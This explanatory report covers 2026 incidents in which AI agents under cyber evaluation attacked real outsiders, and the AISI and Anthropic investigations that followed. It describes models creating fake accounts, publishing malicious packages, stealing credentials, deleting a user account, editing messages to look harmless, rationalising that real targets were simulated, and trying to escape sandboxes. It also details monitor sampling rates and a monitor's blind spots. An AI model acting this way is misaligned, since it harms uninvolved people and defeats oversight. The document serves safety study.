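AISI's basic explanation is that the agents did these things to complete their task. Its blog post names four contributing factors.

The first is persistence. The agent kept looking for a way through, and some of the routes it found involved deceiving people, which nobody had told it to do.

The second factor is hard and faulty tasks. In some runs, the instructions prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution, so an agent that obeyed them could not succeed. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 attacked the forbidden network in seven of the ten runs with such instructions. These attacks stayed inside the exercise and are counted separately from the 19 actions on the internet. The model was right in one sense, since the intended solution used that network, but it crossed an explicit limit without any way of knowing that the limit was a mistake.

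AISI acknowledged that the faulty prompts do not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Failure may still have triggered the behaviour in those runs, since an agent can fail at a solvable task, and the agent in the most serious run had tried permitted methods first. AISI's blog post does not break down the ten runs by type of prompt, so it does not show how much the faulty prompts contributed.

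The third factor was open internet access without monitoring designed for the test. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. General monitoring raised the alarm after the fact, but real-time monitoring of the run could have blocked the first fake account.

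AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or to limit what they did online. According to AISI, it had not been clear that a model with alignment training needed these instructions.

AISI's 35-page technical report catalogues the cases and lists five possible factors instead of four. Out-Law's summary of the five includes the disabled safeguards, which the blog post describes as part of the set-up. In a passage Willison quotes, the report describes the activity as directed at "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". AISI could not yet tell when the agents thought they were in a fictional exercise, and called the evidence mixed.

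### Replaying the attack with better information

Järviniemi and colleagues took up that question in the study AISI posted on 23 October. They used compaction, a feature of long agent runs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, and the model continues from that summary. Mythos 5's summary had described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim", so a mistake made early in the run could affect everything the model did afterwards.

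The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and replaced the misleading words with neutral ones. They added between zero and 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the internet. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

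Once given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its conduct did not change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run. "Continuing" here includes preparing a harmful action as well as carrying one out. Ignorance of the facts therefore cannot be the main reason it continued.

Adding a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK" had a much larger effect, and only three of 25 runs continued. This bears directly on AISI's fourth cause, since a plain prohibition would probably have prevented much of the behaviour. Three in 25 is still far too many to rely on such an instruction. It might also work better in the user's prompt than in a summary presented to the model as its own.

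Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

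Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that an AI must be running the project because it contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers keep such a file. In 21% of answers, the model noted how well the project fitted the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching for that theme. In 12%, it took the year 2026 as a sign of simulation, as Mythos 5 had also done in the package attack that Anthropic disclosed in July.

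Every bad argument the team found supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to finish the task shapes what the model concludes. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer really was a human and mistaken reasoning was always more likely to end in "simulated". Repeating the test with a simulated target would show whether the model also mistakes a simulated target for a real one. Mythos 5 also gave more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, which is stronger evidence because it means lack of ability does not explain them.

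### How common the behaviour is across models

AISI's 100 simulated scenarios show that the behaviour extends beyond one run. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. No other model exceeded 8%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did it. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because its output in 89% of runs included a statement that the results were fabricated.

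The low figures have different explanations. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning, so they might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. AISI could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

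### The changes and the missing reviews

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. It promised to control internet access more tightly, to use monitoring that can block actions during a run, and to reassess how it designs tests, including checking that each task can be solved by the intended route. It advises other evaluators to assume that a capable model may exceed its remit, and to limit in advance what it could do.

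AISI announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it had made all three changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluations. Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This makes the tests safer but somewhat less realistic.

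AISI's account still seems to lack both an independent review and an examination of AISI's own decisions. In August AISI announced that METR would carry out an independent review, though the two were still discussing its scope. By late October AISI was sharing transcripts and access with METR, but no review appears to have come out by early December. Järviniemi and colleagues examined the model's conduct but not AISI's decisions, so a review limited to the transcripts would still leave unexplained why AISI kept internet access open for so long.

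AISI was also auditing its past tests for behaviour it had missed. iTnews reported that by early August AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts containing almost four million messages. It does not appear to have published the results, so it is not known whether agents had acted against outsiders in its tests before July without setting off an alarm.

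## Anthropic revises its explanation, September 2026

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its July explanation of the three intrusions, which was that Claude attacked real companies because a faulty set-up led it to think they were simulated. Anthropic had since questioned the models at different points in the runs and replayed parts of the runs with edited evidence. It concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that the incidents were serious cases of misalignment. It also disclosed a fourth incident, found in August while it was collecting transcripts for METR.

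### The January incident and a wider search

The fourth incident is the oldest, dating from January 2026, three months before the earliest case in the July report. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was attempting a capture-the-flag task in an environment built by the same outside firm. As in the other runs, Anthropic had left out the cyber safeguards, and the prompt wrongly said there was no internet access. The model accidentally broke the exercise by giving the target machine a network address that clashed with another machine's, after which it could no longer reach the target. It understood that the task had become impossible and tried to end the run with a command, but the command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

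The run continued, and the model looked for other ways to reach the flag. It found the same path to the internet that the internal research model later used, and reached a machine whose owner had no part in the test. A file there held a password that gave the model administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to get into, and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when its token budget ran out.

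Anthropic has examined this case only briefly and is less concerned about it than about the other three, largely because the model tried to quit. But the model assumed that whatever it could reach was part of the task. Its reasoning never addressed whether the attack was authorised, and only 1% of its reasoning steps mentioned the possibility that the target was unrelated to the exercise. It also never described its surroundings as simulated.

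After finding this case, Anthropic widened its search from 141,006 runs to roughly 481 million transcripts, including records from training, many tests unrelated to hacking, and subagents (helpers started by another agent). A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

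Finding the known cases again is a useful check on the search, but it is weaker evidence that the search would find unfamiliar kinds of cases. The reviewer was also another copy of Claude. In separate tests, Anthropic found that one kind of monitor, an AI model that reads transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it believed the agent's talk of a simulation.

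### The two faults

The July diagnosis was based on the chain of thought, in which Claude regularly called the real internet a simulation. In September Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". It explained that the first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Its view had already begun to shift by 31 August, when it listed "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task alongside the security failure.

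In its September post, Anthropic calls the first fault biased reasoning, which it defines as interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that favour justifying the model's own actions. The second is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. A model can be reckless without much bias about the facts, as Opus 4.7 was when it attacked a company it knew was real.

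Anthropic had seen milder forms of both. Claude Fable 5, for example, had talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents more severe than anything in its earlier system cards, but not a new kind of misalignment. It also stressed that none of the models coordinated with other agents, tried to hide evidence or pursued a goal beyond the assigned task. Those statements cover only the four incidents in the post. In AISI's test, which Anthropic left for a later assessment, Mythos 5 had edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless and invited other agents to join in.

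### Ways of checking what a model says

To get beyond the models' own accounts, Anthropic combined several kinds of evidence.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | The reasons the model gave as it acted | Models do not write down everything that drives their actions |
| Stopping the record partway and asking the model a question | Doubts it would admit to but had not volunteered | The answer shifts with the wording of the question |
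| Showing a fresh copy of the model each output in isolation | Whether the model can recognise the evidence at all | The fresh copy lacks the context that shaped the original reading |
| Resampling from an edited record | Whether a piece of evidence changes what the model does | The model may be continuing misconduct already in the record |
| Interpretability tools, applied to the model's internal activity | Possible gaps between what the model writes and what it represents internally | The tools can invent explanations or give only single words |

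Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is slightly odd, since Anthropic made the mistake it is correcting by trusting the chain of thought. The comparisons between edited and unedited records seem to be better evidence. Anthropic relied heavily on other language models to grade the results and could not check all of their work, but, as it points out, a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both sides of a comparison. It urges more caution about single percentages.

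### Mythos 5: more doubt, the same actions

Anthropic was most worried by the case in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. Early on, the model noted that the registry's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. Anthropic found that the model described incoming evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of the actions it counted and did not address whether the internet was real in 27%. The model clearly read the evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three actions, about 1%.

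Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time, judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system, so the model could recognise the signs. The gap between 1% and 79% probably overstates the bias, because researchers asked the fresh copies directly whether each output looked real, while the original model had to raise the question itself. The original had also read a prompt saying it had no internet access, which is a fair reason to be more sceptical.

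Resampling avoids much of this problem because it keeps the prompt and the earlier record and changes only a small part of the evidence. Anthropic went back to two points in the run, one where the model was still exploring what it could reach and one where it was about to commit to publishing the package. The researchers edited or added an output to give clearer signs that the system was either real or simulated, such as security certificate details, and let the model continue for five turns.

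At the later point, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays with the real-looking evidence, compared with about 11% otherwise. It went on to act outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, whichever evidence it saw. In one replay, it wrote that this looked like the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

The researchers then added a line to the output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. With that line added, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

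If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, as Anthropic argued in July, weakening that belief should have made attacks less common. Doing so had no clear effect until the evidence that the target was real became conclusive. Mythos 5 seems to have avoided targets it knew were real but accepted a substantial chance of attacking one.

This argument is incomplete because the edits may not have changed the model's view much. Writing that a target "might be real" is a weak commitment. When Anthropic asked at the end of the replays whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems, 17% of answers acknowledged this after real-looking evidence, compared with 10% with no edit, and the margins of error overlapped. AISI's October replay of a different attack addresses much of this problem, because Mythos 5 continued even when it usually acknowledged the harm.

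### What Mythos 5 admitted when asked

The model's answers to questions at other points in the run suggest that its certainty grew for bad reasons. Shortly after it committed to its plan, the model acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, it acknowledged this in almost none of them, although it had seen much more evidence that the internet was real. The figure rose to about 40% after the software replaced the model's record of its work with a summary for the second time, which suggests that the accumulated record had helped sustain the belief.

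The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described its reply as a private note that the operators would not read. It did so in 27% of those answers, compared with 13% of answers to an ordinary question. It admitted possible harm slightly less often just after harmful actions. Anthropic calls both effects small but thinks they suggest that something other than the evidence was shaping the answers.

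When the model conceded some risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took back the concession and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was continuing despite that risk, it called the estimate a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

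Anthropic suspected that momentum played a part, and tested this by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when one turn of work came in between, and 40% when three did. Without a reminder it never stopped. The intervening turns presumably came from the original run, in which case the model was also reading a record of itself apparently ignoring the reminder. That would make the reminder harder to follow than an ordinary one, but long agent runs have the same problem, since an instruction given at the start may be thousands of turns old by the time it matters.

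The interpretability results are the weakest part of the case. At 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the tool that turns internal activity into sentences produced text indicating that the environment was real. Another tool measures how closely internal activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. By this measure, words of doubt such as "probably" were slightly more prominent when the model was describing a simulation. Anthropic considers these results weak evidence of hidden doubts and inconclusive on their own. The first tool also labelled about 4% of the model's answers as rationalisation, but the model was writing out an argument for continuing, so the label may only describe that text.

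### The internal research model's lucky stop

In July Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model, which was unreleased and used for research, had recognised a real company and stopped without prompting. The September experiments left little reason for that encouragement. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

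The model might still have stopped eventually, even with a low rate at any one point. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, the probability of stopping within 100 actions would be $1 - 0.945^{10}$, or about 43%. If its decisions were closely linked, a model that continued once might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which description is more accurate.

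The evidence did have some effect. The model never backed off when the researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, and it always backed off when they began its next reasoning step with a statement that the situation was real.

This model had tried harder than Mythos 5 to find out where it was. After its assigned target shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real. Some evidence did point towards a simulation, such as replies that seemed to arrive too quickly. But the model read only 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while fresh copies read 66% of it that way. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model again wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time.

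The model was also more candid than Mythos 5. When the researchers suggested that its reasoning had been biased, it conceded this at least partly in every answer, and in 28% it reversed its conclusion and accepted that the environment was real. Asked whether it would proceed if it were certain the target was real, the model answered no 225 times out of 300. In 210 of those 225 answers it continued with the task anyway, usually by arguing that this particular target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

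Anthropic also changed the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if it judged that a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. In replays that started when the target shut down, the model always gave up within four turns. In replays that started later, when the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. Together with the Opus 4.6 case, this suggests that a working way to quit might have prevented two of the four incidents. The measure is easy to implement, but it works best before a model has put effort into finding another route, and Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 did not show the same tendency to stop.

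### Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission

Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real website with real users. When questioned during the attack, it identified the target as a real operating company in 89% of answers and its access as authorised in 75%. It usually guessed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise. On average, though, it estimated about a one-in-four chance that the company was real and had nothing to do with the test.

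When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of runs. When the researchers asked exactly who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

The editing experiment gave a much clearer result for this model than for Mythos 5. Without edits, the model went on to interact with the real site in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old barely changed this, which makes sense because the model already accepted that the company was real. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was reading rather than changing things. A firmer note from the operator reduced the figure to zero. For this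 model, the results support Anthropic's July suggestion that clearer limits would have helped. The suggestion is weaker as a defence of the model, because the model could have raised the question of permission itself.

Anthropic also described more serious damage than it had in July. Its July report covered the stolen credentials and the database, and already ranked this incident's impact as the most serious of the three, but did not mention the deleted user account or the chat histories. Deleting an account is more serious than copying rows from a database because it destroys something and directly affects someone who had nothing to do with the test.

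Anthropic also changed which case worried it most. In July it ranked the cases by their effects, with Opus 4.7 first. In September it was most worried about Mythos 5 because that model's reasoning looked worse, although its package reached only security vendors' scanners as far as Anthropic knows. On 10 September Anthropic corrected two details in its new post, and both corrections made the incidents look less serious. The package had been online for less than an hour, not 90 minutes, and the research model had got into one neighbouring system, not several.

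### Replicating the incidents

A handful of runs is too few to measure how often a model behaves like this, so Anthropic built simulated scenarios in which one AI model, acting as an auditor, constructs the situation for the model under test. One scenario was a misconfigured capture-the-flag task whose only solution was out of scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Another scenario consisted of ordinary software and data tasks that the model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

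| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that its newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did far better than Mythos 5. But on the capture-the-flag task they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the difference seems to reflect one unusually bad model more than steady improvement. The sandbox figures show a clearer decline. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but its own chart puts Sonnet 4.6 higher.

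In every harmful run of the capture-the-flag scenario, the model thought the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the rest it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. The newer models did harm only after stating that the environment was a simulation, which is true of a replication. The experiment does not distinguish a model that correctly recognises a test and plays along from one that talks itself into seeing a test, which is more worrying. Anthropic adds that its auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce.

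In the sandbox tasks, six of the eight models tried to cross the boundary in at least a quarter of runs, although nobody had asked them to carry out an attack. This also raises doubts about Anthropic's belief, stated in the post, that the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out an attack. However, the tasks left the models no legitimate way to finish, and Anthropic does not know how often that happens in normal work.

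The last scenario was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, including a message board where other agents had left instructions. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. OpenAI's account of its own incident lacked this sort of comparison. The result supports OpenAI's suggestion that rewards for exploiting loopholes can lead to attacks on outsiders, but it cannot show that this happened at OpenAI, because the model was a different company's and the exploits were deliberately easy.

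### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It first had a grader score 11 models in 12 scenarios designed to bring out the bias, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher means more biased. Most of its older models averaged between 4.5 and 6, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, a regression from Mythos Preview's 2.4.

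Milder versions were present throughout training. In about 2% to 4% of training episodes, a classifier found a model recognising a constraint, arguing its way around it and then breaking it. The most common argument was that the tests would not check for the violation. Rates stayed level or fell during training, so Anthropic thought its training did not directly encourage the behaviour. This is reasonable but limited evidence, since the mild and severe forms did not correlate closely across models.

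A rarer pattern resembled the incidents more closely. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified a reckless or dishonest act by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes clustered in tasks involving mock websites where a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. In one, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was only in a sandbox, which was true. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

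The most concrete finding concerns training that Anthropic left out. Early versions of some tasks were deliberately impossible, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and staff found it much more usable. The company also had weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, and it released the version without them.

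Anthropic now calls leaving these tasks out a mistake made on imperfect information. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of such tasks. That copy's bias score averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for their common starting point. Leaving the tasks out therefore probably made the model worse, but it does not explain where the bias came from. The pre-release tests had shown only a faint sign of the difference, and none combined a hacking exercise, mixed signals about what was real and a task with no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added a test that does.

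### METR's investigation and later findings

Anthropic also announced an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed. These terms are much broader than those METR and Redwood Research had at OpenAI. Anthropic did not say in September who would decide what METR could publish.

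METR's other recent work at the company shows why that could matter. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but redacted nothing. Neither document is the incident investigation, and as of 23 November METR's list of publications still included no report on the incidents.

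Outsiders have been able to check a little of Anthropic's account. Hakan (2026) reports in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, that a member of an online group that searches for traces of AI agents had already identified the package by the time Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript. The member said he had written up his findings about a month before he shared them with the group on 6 September. This confirms that the package existed but doesn't explain why the model published it.

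The strongest support for the revised diagnosis came on 23 October, when Anthropic and AISI each published a study of Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's July test. AISI (2026) noted that Anthropic had done its analysis independently. Anthropic could not blame a misconfigured internet connection this time, and it judged the behaviour severe. In *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, Arghire (2026) summarised the behaviour as "severe overreach and dishonesty". Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other developers' models, so Anthropic's decision about one set of training tasks cannot be the whole cause.

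The two organisations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because the models more often recognise that they are being tested.

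## How the incidents entered Anthropic's and OpenAI's risk ratings

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts of AISI's test, and it did not revise its explanation of its own intrusions until September. OpenAI, by contrast, rates what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm.

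### How a developer argues for a rating

The argument for a risk rating has to cover a model's capabilities, tendencies and opportunities, what the safeguards would catch, and how bad the result would be. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) arranges these points into a formal argument about catastrophic harm. It considers three types of misalignment: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear across a wide range of situations ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones ("context-dependent").

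For each type, Anthropic considers the probability $p$ that it occurs, the expected harm $h$ if it does, and the fraction $u$ of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The risk is the sum over the three types:

$$R = p_1h_1u_1 + p_2h_2u_2 + p_3h_3u_3$$

Under this formula, a company can document dozens of incidents and still call the risk very low. Known misalignment plainly exists, so its probability is close to 1, but Anthropic argues that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent most of it. Unknown pervasive misalignment could do enormous harm, so the argument for low risk depends on it being very unlikely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an "accounting identity" but doubts that anyone can measure its terms.

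Much of the argument also depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to evade Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. If models had them, finding no evidence of serious misalignment would offer little reassurance. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail.

The incidents of 2026 bear on different parts of such an argument:

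| Premise | Most relevant incidents | Effect on the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Models lack the skill for a serious attack | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Weakens it, because the agents exploited unknown flaws and took control of production servers |
| Models rarely try to do harm | Opus 4.7's attack on a company it knew was real, and Mythos 5's on a GitHub project | Weakens it, although both models were pursuing assigned tasks |
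| Models lack the opportunity | The tests at Irregular with a live internet connection | Weakens it, because developers were wrong about what their models could reach |
| Safeguards would catch an attempt | OpenAI's alert of 27 June and AISI's three-day delay | Weakens it for monitoring, but shows little about filters that were off |
| The harm would fall far short of a catastrophe | All the published cases | Fits it so far |

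The fourth premise is the hardest to judge from tests with safeguards off. Anthropic reported in September that the cyber classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. The classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. This is good evidence about products with those classifiers. However, the August report treats catastrophic harm from customers' use as less likely than harm from use inside Anthropic, where the company relies heavily on monitors that read transcripts afterwards. One such monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion.

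### "Very low", from summer 2025 to April 2026

Anthropic produced its first rating as practice. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required a full argument about misalignment only once a model passed a capability threshold that none had reached, and the company wanted to find the problems with writing one before it had to. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of autonomous misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It is called a risk report instead of a safety case because it describes the existing risk and does not argue that the risk met a level set in advance.

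The pilot focused on Claude Opus 4. Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not consider this sufficient and also examined the most likely routes to harm one by one. An internal team and METR each reviewed the work with access to additional evidence. Both agreed with the stated level of risk but doubted some of the argument and evidence. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also intended the conclusion to cover some future models within a specified scope.

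By February 2026 the capability threshold had become harder to apply. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but said ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore committed to writing a report on every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 rated the risk "very low but not negligible", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

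That report already had to account for incidents, including the unauthorised emails and the model's aggressive search for access tokens. Anthropic attributed them to a model trying to finish its task by any available means, and thought prompting could correct the behaviour. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in some places.

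Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its policy and replaced these reports on single models with Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February rated the risk from sabotage "very low", and gave the same rating to the risk that AI might automate research fast enough to cause a catastrophe. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote of the second rating, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was criticizing the argument, and the conclusion could still be true. Anthropic planned changes in response, which METR (2026) covered in an updated review in May.

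In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It did not think that the model's reckless acts and rare cover-ups implied a significantly higher risk of seriously harmful actions. Anthropic thus expected little harm from a known misalignment with a high probability. The same tendency led to attacks on outsiders in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July.

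### August 2026: "low", as a precaution

The August report covers the period up to 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, but Anthropic also took later events into account. It discussed AISI's test of Mythos 5, which ran from 25 to 28 July. It also wrote that the break-in had made it less confident in one of its supporting claims, that training is unlikely to produce a pervasively misaligned model unless someone tries to produce one.

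*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, identifies AISI's test as the main reason for the higher rating. Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because it had become more uncertain, though it wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating.

Raising the rating was a sensible response to transcripts that Anthropic had not read, but it left the rating only loosely connected to the argument. Anthropic did not give new estimates of the harm from known misalignment or the chance that safeguards would stop it, so a reader cannot work out what finding would bring the rating back down or raise it to "medium".

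Mowshowitz thinks the old rating of "very low" was untenable in any case. The total risk also includes misalignment that someone creates deliberately, for instance by tampering with training data, and Anthropic rates that risk "low". A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall risk cannot be "very low" if the terms mean the same thing in both ratings. They may not, because, as Mowshowitz also points out, Anthropic does not define them strictly. He was inclined to call the risk "medium".

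Another rating in the same report changed for a much more definite reason, an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's protection against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 data vendor workers used Claude without the filters that block dangerous biology. The setting that turned the filters off also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged.

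Anthropic searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. It still retroactively raised its February rating for the less novel chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", because the original rating had wrongly assumed that the filters were on. The cyber incidents did not contradict an assumption so directly, which may be why Anthropic could raise the other rating only as a precaution, not as a correction.

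### An attack with no chapter of its own

Hacking is not one of the dangers that Anthropic's policy requires it to rate. The incidents could therefore affect only the rating for misalignment, and that chapter concentrates on eight routes to catastrophe:

- holding back effort on safety research
- sabotaging particular safety research
- planting weaknesses in code for later models to use
- corrupting later models' training data
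- copying itself out of the company and operating on its own
- running a hidden deployment inside the company
- undermining research at other AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

An attempt to plant malicious code in a stranger's GitHub project does not fit neatly into any of the eight routes. It matters for the rating as evidence of how a model behaves, and its effect on the victim counts for little. Mowshowitz objects that the chapter is about intentional harm, whereas most of the damage at OpenAI was a side effect of agents pursuing their tasks. That damage included interference with OpenAI's own training process, which resembles several of the routes, except that the agents did not intend to undermine anything.

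The incidents bear more directly on the claim that Anthropic would notice. Anthropic argues that a model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, that many of those attempts would occur where monitors could see them, and that staff would catch at least one. Its main monitoring system reads a sample of internal use, with rates that depend on the kind of traffic:

| Traffic read by the monitor that sees prompts as well as outputs | Share sampled |
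|---|---|
| Potentially harmful tool calls from common coding set-ups | 25% |
| Other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| All traffic | 0.02%, not consistently |

A second monitor reads only the model's outputs and fully covers the most common agent setups. Software then filters out false alarms, and researchers examine about 50 cases a week. Mowshowitz notes that this filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two categories it also discards most of the real cases.

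*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the incidents behind the higher rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. This may be true of Anthropic's own tests, but AISI ran its test itself, so it is unclear why Anthropic's monitoring of internal use would have covered it.

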